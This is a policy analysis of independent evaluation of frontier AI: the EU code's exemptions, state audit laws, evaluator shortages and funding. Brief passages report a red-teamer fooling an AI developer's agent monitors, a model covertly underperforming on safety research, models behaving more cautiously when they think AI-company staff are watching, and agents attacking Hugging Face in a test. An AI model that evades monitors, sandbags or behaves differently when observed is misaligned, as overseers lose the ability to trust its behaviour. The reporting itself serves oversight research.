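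The developer also writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and include at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer attaches any available reports by outside evaluators and explains why it chose those evaluators. The AI Office normally receives the unredacted report by the time the model goes on sale. The code asks outside evaluators to test the model, but not to criticise the developer's report as METR does with Anthropic's.

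Under the code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The code doesn't specify whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. A fee from one of an evaluator's 50 clients probably would not, but a contract that supplied half of its income might. Almost a year after the code came out, the AI Office was still inviting experts to a workshop on how independent and how qualified evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

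#### Models that resemble an earlier one

The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A new model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the earlier model on simple, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and it has no known feature that would materially increase the risk. This sensibly saves evaluators' time, since a slightly cheaper version of an existing model rarely needs a full outside review.

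The earlier model does not need to have had an outside evaluation. It qualifies if it was on the market before the code came out, or if the developer has completed its own full assessment and reported it to the AI Office. In either case, the developer must know the model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The exemption also allows small improvements in ability, which could add up. Suppose outsiders test model A, and the developer treats two points on a benchmark as a minor improvement. Model B scores two points higher and goes without outside evaluation. Once the developer has assessed and reported model B, it can compare model C with B instead of A. After five such steps, the newest model would score ten points higher than the last one that outsiders tested. The developer must be satisfied at each step that the risk has not materially increased, but an outsider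 would otherwise have checked that judgement. Requiring developers to always compare new models with one that outsiders have tested would close this gap.

#### When the developer finds nobody

The second exemption applies when a developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then release the model, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify its use of the exemption in its report to the AI Office.

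The code already requires a safety margin, so a developer could allow for the uncertainty by widening that margin. Suppose a developer considers a score of 60 dangerous and normally releases only models that score below 50, in case its tests are slightly wrong. Without an outside evaluator to catch mistakes, it might lower the limit to 45. A model that scored 47 would then need stronger safeguards before release, although the developer could have released it after a satisfactory outside evaluation. A developer that expected this would have a good reason to find an evaluator. But the code does not specify how much wider the margin should be, so a developer that lowered its limit from 50 to 49 could argue that it had complied.

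A 20-day call may also be too short to find evaluators who exist but are busy. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a developer that opened its call 40 business days before release would have just enough time for the call and the evaluation, and none to negotiate a contract. In the earlier queueing example, a single team that was busy 80 per cent of the time took an average of 100 business days to finish a case, including the wait, which would be too long for this developer. The word "early" presumably means that developers should start sooner, but the code does not specify by how much.

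There is a good case for some exemption, because without one a handful of busy evaluators could hold up a model for months, and a developer in a hurry might appoint someone unqualified to satisfy the rule. But a developer could abuse the exemption by searching half-heartedly, or by offering a fee and conditions that no good evaluator would accept. Under the code, developers promise evaluators adequate access, information and time, so an offer that clearly lacked these would be hard to defend. Publishing the terms offered in each failed search would help the AI Office tell a real shortage from an unattractive offer, because evaluators who had been available could say so.

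The exemption is also more generous than Europe's treatment of new medical devices, which had to wait when notified bodies had a backlog.

The public may find it hard to learn how often developers use either exemption. Developers send the justification to the AI Office. They have to publish only a summary of the report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe.

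A model that misses its outside evaluation before release may still get outside scrutiny afterwards. Under the code, developers should also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to each model on the market, including a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, its chains of thought. Under the European Commission's text, developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. With this access, an evaluator who was busy before release could start work a few months later. But a model that counts as similarly safe is exempt here too, and the model may cause harm before the testing is done.

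#### Where the exemption came from

Soder and Oueslati (2025) write in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that outside assessment was probably the most disputed measure in the drafting of the code. They wanted it to be compulsory, but because the field was still young, they proposed an exception if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The 20 business days in the final text equal four weeks, though this does not prove that the drafters took the idea from Soder and Oueslati.

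Microsoft wanted outside assessment to be optional. In April 2025 its German subsidiary sent the German economics ministry a paper called *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which the Bundestag's lobbying register lists among the company's submissions (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The paper proposed that the code merely encourage outside assessment, and only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones and the developer lacked the expertise to assess them but could find qualified assessors.

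The final code resembles a compromise. It makes outside evaluation the default, as Soder and Oueslati wanted, but its two exemptions roughly match two of Microsoft's conditions. They cover models that add no material risk and developers that can find no suitable evaluator. The drafters did not adopt Microsoft's most important condition, that a developer must lack enough expertise of its own before outside evaluation is required. The largest developers could nearly always have claimed enough expertise, so they would seldom have needed outside evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the draft as much weaker than the first version in other respects, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exclude themselves from outside assessment.

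### New laws in California, Illinois and Virginia

California passed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, a state agency will designate *independent verification organisations* (IVOs) for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must convene working groups to identify standards and develop procedures, and each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law gave the agency until 1 January 2028, though Executive Order N-9-26 has since brought deadlines forward.

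The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Nobody may offer or carry out an AI audit in California without registering, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Auditors must also meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so California is building up a supply of evaluators before it creates the demand. Europe did the opposite with medical devices, giving notified bodies more work before it had authorised enough of them. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, called the laws a first step that more rules are likely to follow. If those rules are slow to arrive, evaluators may have few clients, and an organisation that depends on paid audits may not survive until the rules come.

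An earlier version of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer for certification. If an approved private organisation had certified an AI system and someone injured by it sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have increased demand for certificates, but also for lenient certifiers, because a careless review would have given a developer the same legal protection as a thorough one. The legislature later removed the provision.

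A California State Assembly analysis of another earlier version of the bill distinguished audits of whether an AI system complies with state law from assessments against an "advanced safety standard". An agency that designates organisations for both should probably test them separately for each, because a firm that is good at checking records may know little about biological weapons.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker has signed into law, goes further. It requires frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit and sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for outside audits of AI. Developers must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its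 cybersecurity and its internal governance. This makes it harder for a company to escape scrutiny by leaving out an important subject, though it can still describe its tests vaguely.

A yearly audit suits a company's governance, which changes more slowly than its models. An auditor could check whether the company applied its framework to every model it released during the year, but the audit would not necessarily show whether any of those models was safe.

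In Virginia, HB 797 directed a legislative commission to recommend how to license independent AI auditors, so legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

### The Massachusetts amendment

The most detailed American text is the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered in July to an economic development bill. It would apply to large frontier developers and explicitly separates in-house review from external review.

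Each year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its legal duties, including the duty to follow its published safety framework. The auditor would also assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the rules. The developer would publish the audit report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

A second review would concern the risks themselves. Every 180 days, the developer would publish a risk report with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. An outside evaluator would then independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and examine whether the models' ability to automate AI research increased those risks. The evaluator would also critique the developer's report, including its redactions, and state any disagreement with its conclusions. This combines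 a repeat arrangement with a reliance arrangement, so the evaluator could find both dangers the report omitted and faults in its reasoning.

The developer would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report and conduct an outside evaluation at least every 120 days. If the reports come exactly 180 days apart and each evaluation starts within 30 days of a report, two such evaluations start at least 150 days apart, so the developer would need another in between, making about four a year. A developer that published a risk report every 120 days instead would need only about three.

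Ten developers on the 180-day schedule would need about 40 evaluations a year. METR took nine weeks to review a single section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. If a full evaluation took that long, at least seven teams would have to work year-round. The amendment would let a developer divide the work among several outsiders, provided that together they covered everything. This would help small organisations that know only one subject, such as biology. Each evaluator would have to state clearly what it had examined, which would reduce the risk that the public mistakes approval of one section for approval of the whole.

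The findings could still arrive late. If an evaluator started 30 days after a risk report, worked for nine weeks and then took the maximum of another 30 days to publish, the public would read the findings about four months after the risk report and only two months before the next one. The European code, by contrast, places the outside evaluation before a model goes on sale. But a regular schedule would let evaluators plan their work more easily than if they had to wait for each release, and the reports would cover models that the company used only internally if these were materially more capable than its public ones.

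#### Money and independence

The amendment uses nearly the same definition of independence as the European code, but also covers payment. If no other funding existed, a developer could pay its evaluator reasonable market rates, but the payment could not depend on the findings. Before starting work, the evaluator would have to tell the developer and the attorney general about its sources of funding for the job and its other recent work for the company.

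This resembles the arrangement that failed with Gujarat's pollution auditors, because the developer would still choose its reviewer and might hire the same one four times a year. Disclosure would reveal that relationship but not end it. The amendment would also have the attorney general provide or arrange shared funding, if the legislature appropriated the money. It would allow the attorney general to rate evaluators on their rigour and their record of finding real problems, but ratings would help only if they brought the best-rated evaluators more work, and a developer free to choose might prefer someone else.

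#### Qualifications and a shortage

The attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to develop a plan that includes standards for evaluators. Companies would have to hire evaluators from 1 January 2027, or from 180 days after they first qualified as large developers, if that was later. Developers might therefore have to hire evaluators before the state had decided who was qualified. They could rely on the amendment's general rules on competence and independence, but their evaluator might later turn out not to meet the official standard.

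The amendment contains no exemption for a developer that cannot find an evaluator. This would give developers a strong reason to book early, pay well and support new evaluation organisations. But if there were too few evaluators, some developers would have to break the law or accept hurried work. A temporary exemption with a fixed end date would give new evaluators time to start up without letting developers use the shortage to avoid evaluation indefinitely.

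### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a legislative framework that is close to the Massachusetts text, which appeared a month later and uses some of the same wording. The framework would apply to companies that train models above a certain size and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and, starting within six months of the law's enactment, regularly engage a qualified independent evaluator.

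The evaluator would receive the unredacted report, access to the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish its own view of the report. It could publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review.

This is stricter than Anthropic's practice, since its policy requires outside reviews only in limited cases and the company could have vetoed two of METR's. A company can consistently ask for a law that goes further than its voluntary promises, because the law would bind its competitors too. This law would also be easier for Anthropic to obey than for most companies, since it already writes such reports.

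To stop companies from seeking out the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests pooled funding. Random assignment and pooled funding were both part of the package that worked in Gujarat. Anthropic's framework leaves out Gujarat's repeat measurements, but Anthropic favours a government agency with its own evaluators, who could carry them out.

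The framework acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It does not exempt companies that look for an evaluator and fail to find one, but it proposes that a government agency could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. This might solve the problem of who pays, but it would solve the shortage of evaluators only if the government could recruit people whom private evaluators and AI companies also want.

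#### When an evaluation could stop a model

Publishing an evaluation may embarrass a company but does not require it to change anything. Anthropic's framework lists ways for an agency to go further. The agency could act if a company had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough or had too little time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

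These options would make the quality of the evaluation matter much more to developers, since one that gave an evaluator only a week might lose the right to release its next model. They would also put more pressure on evaluators. If one sentence in a report could cost a developer billions of dollars, the developer would have more to gain from hiring an evaluator who would leave it out, so the rules on choosing evaluators would need to be stronger.

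To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court, or might be allowed to act only on these listed grounds and not on its own view of the risk. The second safeguard would leave the decision largely to the developer and its evaluator. If both missed a danger that the agency noticed, the agency could not act unless it also found fault with how they had done the work.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's June framework had asked governments to explore licensing and had listed several other possible grounds for action. The bill would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had said that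 Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest in its framework. The company said it would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

### Industry objections and replies

Microsoft argued in its paper on the European code that requiring outside assessment would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit, because few outsiders could assess such risks and the science and standards were immature. A California Chamber of Commerce representative called the state's AB 1405 "premature" for similar reasons and warned that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of uneven quality, according to Citizen Portal.

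Supporters reply that new evaluators will not appear until they can expect clients. Soder and Oueslati argue that a firm requirement gives organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. They also want government grants and competitions to help new evaluators, and an accreditation scheme to maintain standards.

Europe's experience with medical devices partly supports each side. The stricter rules eventually attracted many more authorised notified bodies, but the EU had to postpone its deadlines in the meantime. AI evaluators may be able to start sooner because they do not need the same lengthy authorisation. Licensing schemes like the one Virginia is considering could remove that advantage.

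The Chamber of Commerce was right that being on a register doesn't show that an auditor is competent. California's answer is the working groups under SB 813, which are supposed to identify the missing standards. Writing the standards first would have been safer, but people who have never audited an AI company may not know which standards matter. The state can at least use a register to see who is doing audits, and so whose work it should examine.

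Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Soder and Oueslati point out that outside assessment costs little compared with the millions or billions these companies spend training a model. But outside assessment also takes time from the company's own safety staff, who are scarce too and have to answer questions and prepare access. This is a reason to avoid duplicate reviews in several states. If Illinois and Massachusetts accepted the same compliance audit, for example, a developer would have to explain its records only once.

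Microsoft also argued that the code should not insist on external testing, because a recital in the AI Act lets developers use internal or external testing. The Act does not require outside evaluation in every case, but the code is voluntary, so a company that objects can refuse to sign and show in another way that it has met its obligations. The AI Office must then judge whether internal testing alone was enough, which it can do only if it has capable staff of its own. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter recommended increasing the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

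Microsoft also complained that the draft favoured evaluators with formal qualifications such as doctorates. The final code accepts a doctorate as one sign of expertise in the teams that test models, but it also accepts equivalent research or engineering experience, three years' relevant work, or having designed a well-regarded test. This widens the pool of evaluators while still requiring expertise, which is probably right for a field in which some of the best evaluators are too young to have had long careers.

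Better qualifications won't solve a more basic problem. Tests that reliably measure what an evaluator wants to know are still hard to design, and experts disagree about which risks matter most, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A developer's own tests have the same weakness, so this is not a good reason to rely on them alone. Lawmakers do have reason to be careful about which legal consequences depend on a single result. For instance, a disputed test score can reasonably trigger a second evaluation by another team, even if it is too uncertain to justify a permanent ban.

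## The shortage of AI evaluators and the proposed remedies

A second evaluation requires a second team, and few organisations can test the most capable AI models. In October, CNBC (2026) described the field as mostly small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, along with larger accounting and consulting firms such as Accenture. METR's website listed fewer than 50 full-time staff. Ten developers covered by the Massachusetts amendment could keep at least seven teams busy all year.

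The number of evaluation organisations overstates the capacity to assess catastrophic risks, because many of them do other work. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, but it builds tests of how well models perform tasks in particular industries. People who are good at that may know nothing about biological weapons.

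### People, money and access

METR no longer seems to be short of money. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites, and announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over six months. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years. Still, METR had asked in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) for only about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026.

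METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the problem is a lack of talent, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Paying all 35 that much would have cost $17.6 million a year, so $71 million would have covered their salaries for about four years.

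AI companies want to hire many of the same people as METR, and unlike METR, they can offer a permanent job inside the company that has the newest models. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in those subjects. Companies have at least as much reason to hire model testers as to hire economists and philosophers.

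Hiring more evaluators would not help much if developers gave them too little time and access to the model. In the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Several teams often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. If four teams share a connection that allows 10,000 test runs a day, each team gets 2,500 on average, however many people it employs.

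Good tests can also be expensive. One company asked the evaluator EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test in which models would exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 for one test would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of running it.

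Evaluators need strong security too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Small organisations find such spending harder to afford. If adequate protection costs $1 million a year, it adds $20,000 per person at an evaluator with 50 staff and $200,000 at one with five.

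The tests also go out of date. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest test of hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, and the institute said a model had solved the test the first time it was used, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The test can no longer show how much more capable the next model is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research are getting harder to measure.

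The scarcest resource is therefore probably people who can invent new tests and interpret the results, and they take years to train. Developers could give evaluators more time and better access much sooner, so those changes would probably bring the quickest gains.

### Licences that the state can revoke

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. The panel wants the state to set minimum safety standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models, according to Random Lengths News. Testing during training matters because a model can do harm before its release. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The recommendations are not law, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

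CalMatters reports that the panel also wants California to license independent verification organisations and to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. California's new laws already provide for designating these organisations and registering auditors. The risk of losing a licence would give evaluators a reason to avoid careless work, even if a client would be happy with it.

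The threat of revoking an evaluator's licence is less convincing when evaluators are scarce, as it is with the Big Four audit firms. California could make the penalty easier to use by licensing evaluators separately for each subject. An organisation that did poor work on biological risks could then lose its licence for that subject and continue to test AI models' hacking skills.

Licensing also doesn't train evaluators, and it could temporarily reduce their number, as happened when Europe made its notified bodies reapply. Provisional licences for experienced organisations would avoid a sudden drop, but would also let some weak evaluators stay in business longer.

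Critics also fear that compulsory audits will become a formality. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the report, said that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

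Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law on auditor registration, also worries that companies may test their models for show, but she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on what it requires evaluators to examine. A rule that a company must "obtain an audit" would encourage companies to buy the cheapest one available. A rule that evaluators must be able to choose some of their own tests would be harder to satisfy with a formality.

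### State assignment

The California panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, instead of letting companies hire them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. Bauer-Kahan said she had heard the same from other evaluators.

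Saurous's remark is striking because METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free use of the companies' models. Paying evaluators from another source would therefore not remove the pressure on them, because companies could still deny them access. Having the state assign evaluators would remove much of that pressure, provided the law also gave them a right to see the models and internal records.

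Random assignment was one of several changes that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest, but the experiment did not test it separately. It also works less well when there are few evaluators to choose from, particularly if only one understands the risk in question. The state could start by assigning evaluators for the more common subjects, such as hacking, and let developers object only for a specific reason, such as a conflict of interest. Officials would also need enough expertise to know who could do the work.

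### Pooled funding and California's surcharge

With pooled funding, companies or governments pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present arrangement to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic also thinks evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

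A pool could be large without costing developers much. If ten companies each spent at least $1 billion a year on research and development, a levy of half a per cent would raise at least $50 million, nearly four times what METR received in 2024. The money would not immediately produce more experts, but a steady income would let evaluators hire and train people before they had a particular contract.

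Companies that pay into a fund may also want to control it. A fixed formula for contributions and a board without company representatives would make this harder. The fund would still do little to reduce evaluators' leniency if each developer could choose which evaluator the fund paid, so pooling is most useful when evaluators are assigned to developers.

California's panel proposed supporting CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access to AI, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. Evaluators might benefit if they could run tests on CalCompute, but the surcharge would not pay their salaries or reduce their dependence on clients.

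A surcharge on fees also makes thorough reviews more expensive. A 10 per cent surcharge would add $200,000 to the cost of an extensive $2 million review, but only $20,000 to the cost of a $200,000 one. A developer whose evaluator charged nothing, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack, would owe nothing. A levy on developers' revenue or research spending would raise money without rewarding them for choosing less thorough reviews.

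### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to verify the slowdown. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. A voluntary accord that President Trump presented that month encouraged companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

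Some evidence already suggests that working inside a company helps evaluators. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitors that watch the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a hostile model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. An evaluator who had only read a description of the monitors could hardly have established either point.

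Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as one with none. But he fears that evaluators who have a desk in the office and go for drinks with the staff will struggle to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

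Evaluators could rotate between companies every few months, and colleagues outside the company could review their conclusions. Rotation would take time, because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems, and it might be difficult with so few evaluators. If METR placed two evaluators at each of five developers, those ten people would be at least a fifth of its staff, not counting the outside reviewers.

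The first arrangements leave some of these problems unsolved. Anthropic has brought in employees of Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess its models' behaviour. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would fund their own work.

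Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo regards any right to redact as a fatal weakness. Deciding what counts as proprietary can be difficult. In METR's November report on Anthropic, the company redacted the analysis of what might stop AI research from accelerating further, according to thezvi. That analysis could help a competitor, but it would also help the public judge how soon the danger might grow. A court or regulator could read the full text and settle disputes over redactions, so that the company does not make the final decision.

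Embedded evaluators should also avoid looking like employees to the models they test. Transluce found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company, though the average effect was small. An evaluator who uses a company account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

### Public evaluators for sensitive tests

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly harm outsiders, claims were expensive to verify and auditors had to handle secret information. The paper therefore recommends that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that examine a model's internal workings.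 Private firms could audit management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers.

A public evaluator could use government security clearances to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. That judgement requires classified knowledge, which a private evaluator may have no lawful access to. A public evaluator also does not lose income when it criticises a developer, and it could repeat a sample of private evaluators' tests.

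Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that large jurisdictions such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for AI evaluation. They looked at who audits in each industry but did not measure which arrangement prevents the most harm. Regulators of dangerous industries may rely on public auditors because this works better, or because voters demanded it after an accident.

Governments may struggle to staff a public evaluation body. Recruiting 200 people from existing evaluators and AI companies would leave fewer for private review, at least for some years. The body could also become unstable for political reasons. Chris Fall resigned as head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in July 2026 after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A resignation need not disrupt the technical work, but evaluators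 who depend on one government for money and access are vulnerable if its priorities change. Keeping some private evaluators with their own funding would limit the damage from such a change.

### Assurance levels and an overseer

Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that could help direct scarce evaluators to the developers that most need them. Level 1, which matches the best current practice, would be the starting point for frontier AI in general. Companies with the most advanced models would soon have to reach level 2, where evaluators see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly.

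A published level would also let readers see how much checking lay behind a favourable conclusion. Without one, they could easily miss, for example, how much more METR saw for one of its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report than for the other.

Brundage and colleagues also want a conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. Suppose evaluators find that a model is safe as long as it has no internet access. If the developer then connects it to the internet, the conclusion should expire that day instead of at the next yearly review. This would make old reports less misleading but could create much more work for evaluators. Monitoring changes automatically would help, because human evaluators would need to return only for the important ones.

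To keep standards high, Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors at several levels, with separate endorsements for specialties, and creating a nonprofit overseer modelled on the PCAOB. The overseer could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors, and the government would approve its standards. This would make it harder for a company to present a weak review as a strong one.

The overseer would need experts too, though not many. If evaluators completed 40 nine-week reviews a year and the overseer repeated a tenth of them in full, it would need 36 team-weeks, less than a year's work for one team. A more serious objection is that politicians can weaken an overseer, as the PCAOB's recent budget cuts and change of leadership suggest. If the overseer published its inspection methods and results every year, a sudden decline would at least be easier to notice.

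Other parts of the plan aim to increase the supply of evaluators. Legal protection for good-faith safety research would let more outsiders gain experience without an invitation from a developer. Governments could also require audits of the AI systems they buy, which would give new firms a more predictable income. Some recruits can be early in their careers. In the first half of 2026, METR hired researchers straight from PhD programmes and gave full-time jobs to some of its contractors.

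### Using AI to review AI

AI models could relieve the shortage if they could decide which safety claims deserve an expert's attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a closely related skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time.

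With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may be noticeably better than chance or barely better. Most of the other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. A model that does well on those tests may still be a poor judge of research proposals.

The human figure also overstates the experts' performance, because it covers only pairs on which someone had a strong opinion. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53 per cent before the discussions and the selection of clear cases. A human screener would find many ordinary cases difficult too.

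Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions, getting 69 per cent right. If these were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. A screener with this bias might favour a safety argument that neatly answers the developer's question, even if that question is the wrong one.

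Models do much better when their work is easy to check. METR found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, but were clearly weaker at tasks requiring strategic judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

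Suppose an evaluator has 100 pairs of possible investigations and time for one from each pair. If the TASTE results carried over, Fable 5 would pick the better one about 60 times and an expert about 77 times, compared with 50 for random choice. The model's 10 extra good choices are worth having if the expert has no time to choose, but it would be reckless to let the model close cases that nobody else will read.

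An AI screen is safer when it can add cases to the experts' list but cannot remove any. For example, it could search millions of transcripts for signs of misbehaviour, while people decide which risks to search for and read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. The choice of model also matters. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16 per cent on matched tasks presented as improving AI capabilities.

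### Dividing 24 evaluator-weeks

Until there are more evaluators, someone has to decide where the existing ones spend their time. Suppose a small organisation has 24 evaluator-weeks to examine three models, each in four areas of risk (hacking, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control), for a total of 12 areas. The developers have rated four as high risk and eight as low.

Suppose also that each week of work on an area has a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious problem if one exists. After w weeks, the chance of having found it is:

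1 − 0.7ʷ

Two weeks give a 51 per cent chance, four weeks 76 per cent and six weeks 88 per cent. The organisation could spend two weeks on every area, or six weeks on each of the four high-rated areas and none on the rest. It could also spend four weeks on each high-rated area and the remaining eight weeks, a third of its time, on the low-rated areas, at one week each.

The best choice depends on how good the developers' ratings are. The table shows how many serious problems the organisation would find on average over ten such rounds, if 16 existed in total:

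| Where the 16 serious problems are | Equal division | Only high-rated areas | One-third reserved for low-rated areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ratings: 12 in high-rated areas, 4 in low-rated | 8.2 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Weak ratings: 8 in high-rated areas, 8 in low-rated | 8.2 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Misleading ratings: 4 in high-rated areas, 12 in low-rated | 8.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 |

If the ratings are good, the organisation loses very little by reserving a third of the time for use elsewhere, because evaluators seldom find anything in the fifth and sixth weeks on a high-rated area that they missed in the first four. If the ratings are weak, the organisation finds more problems by keeping this reserve than with either of the other two options. An equal division does better only when the ratings are badly misleading.

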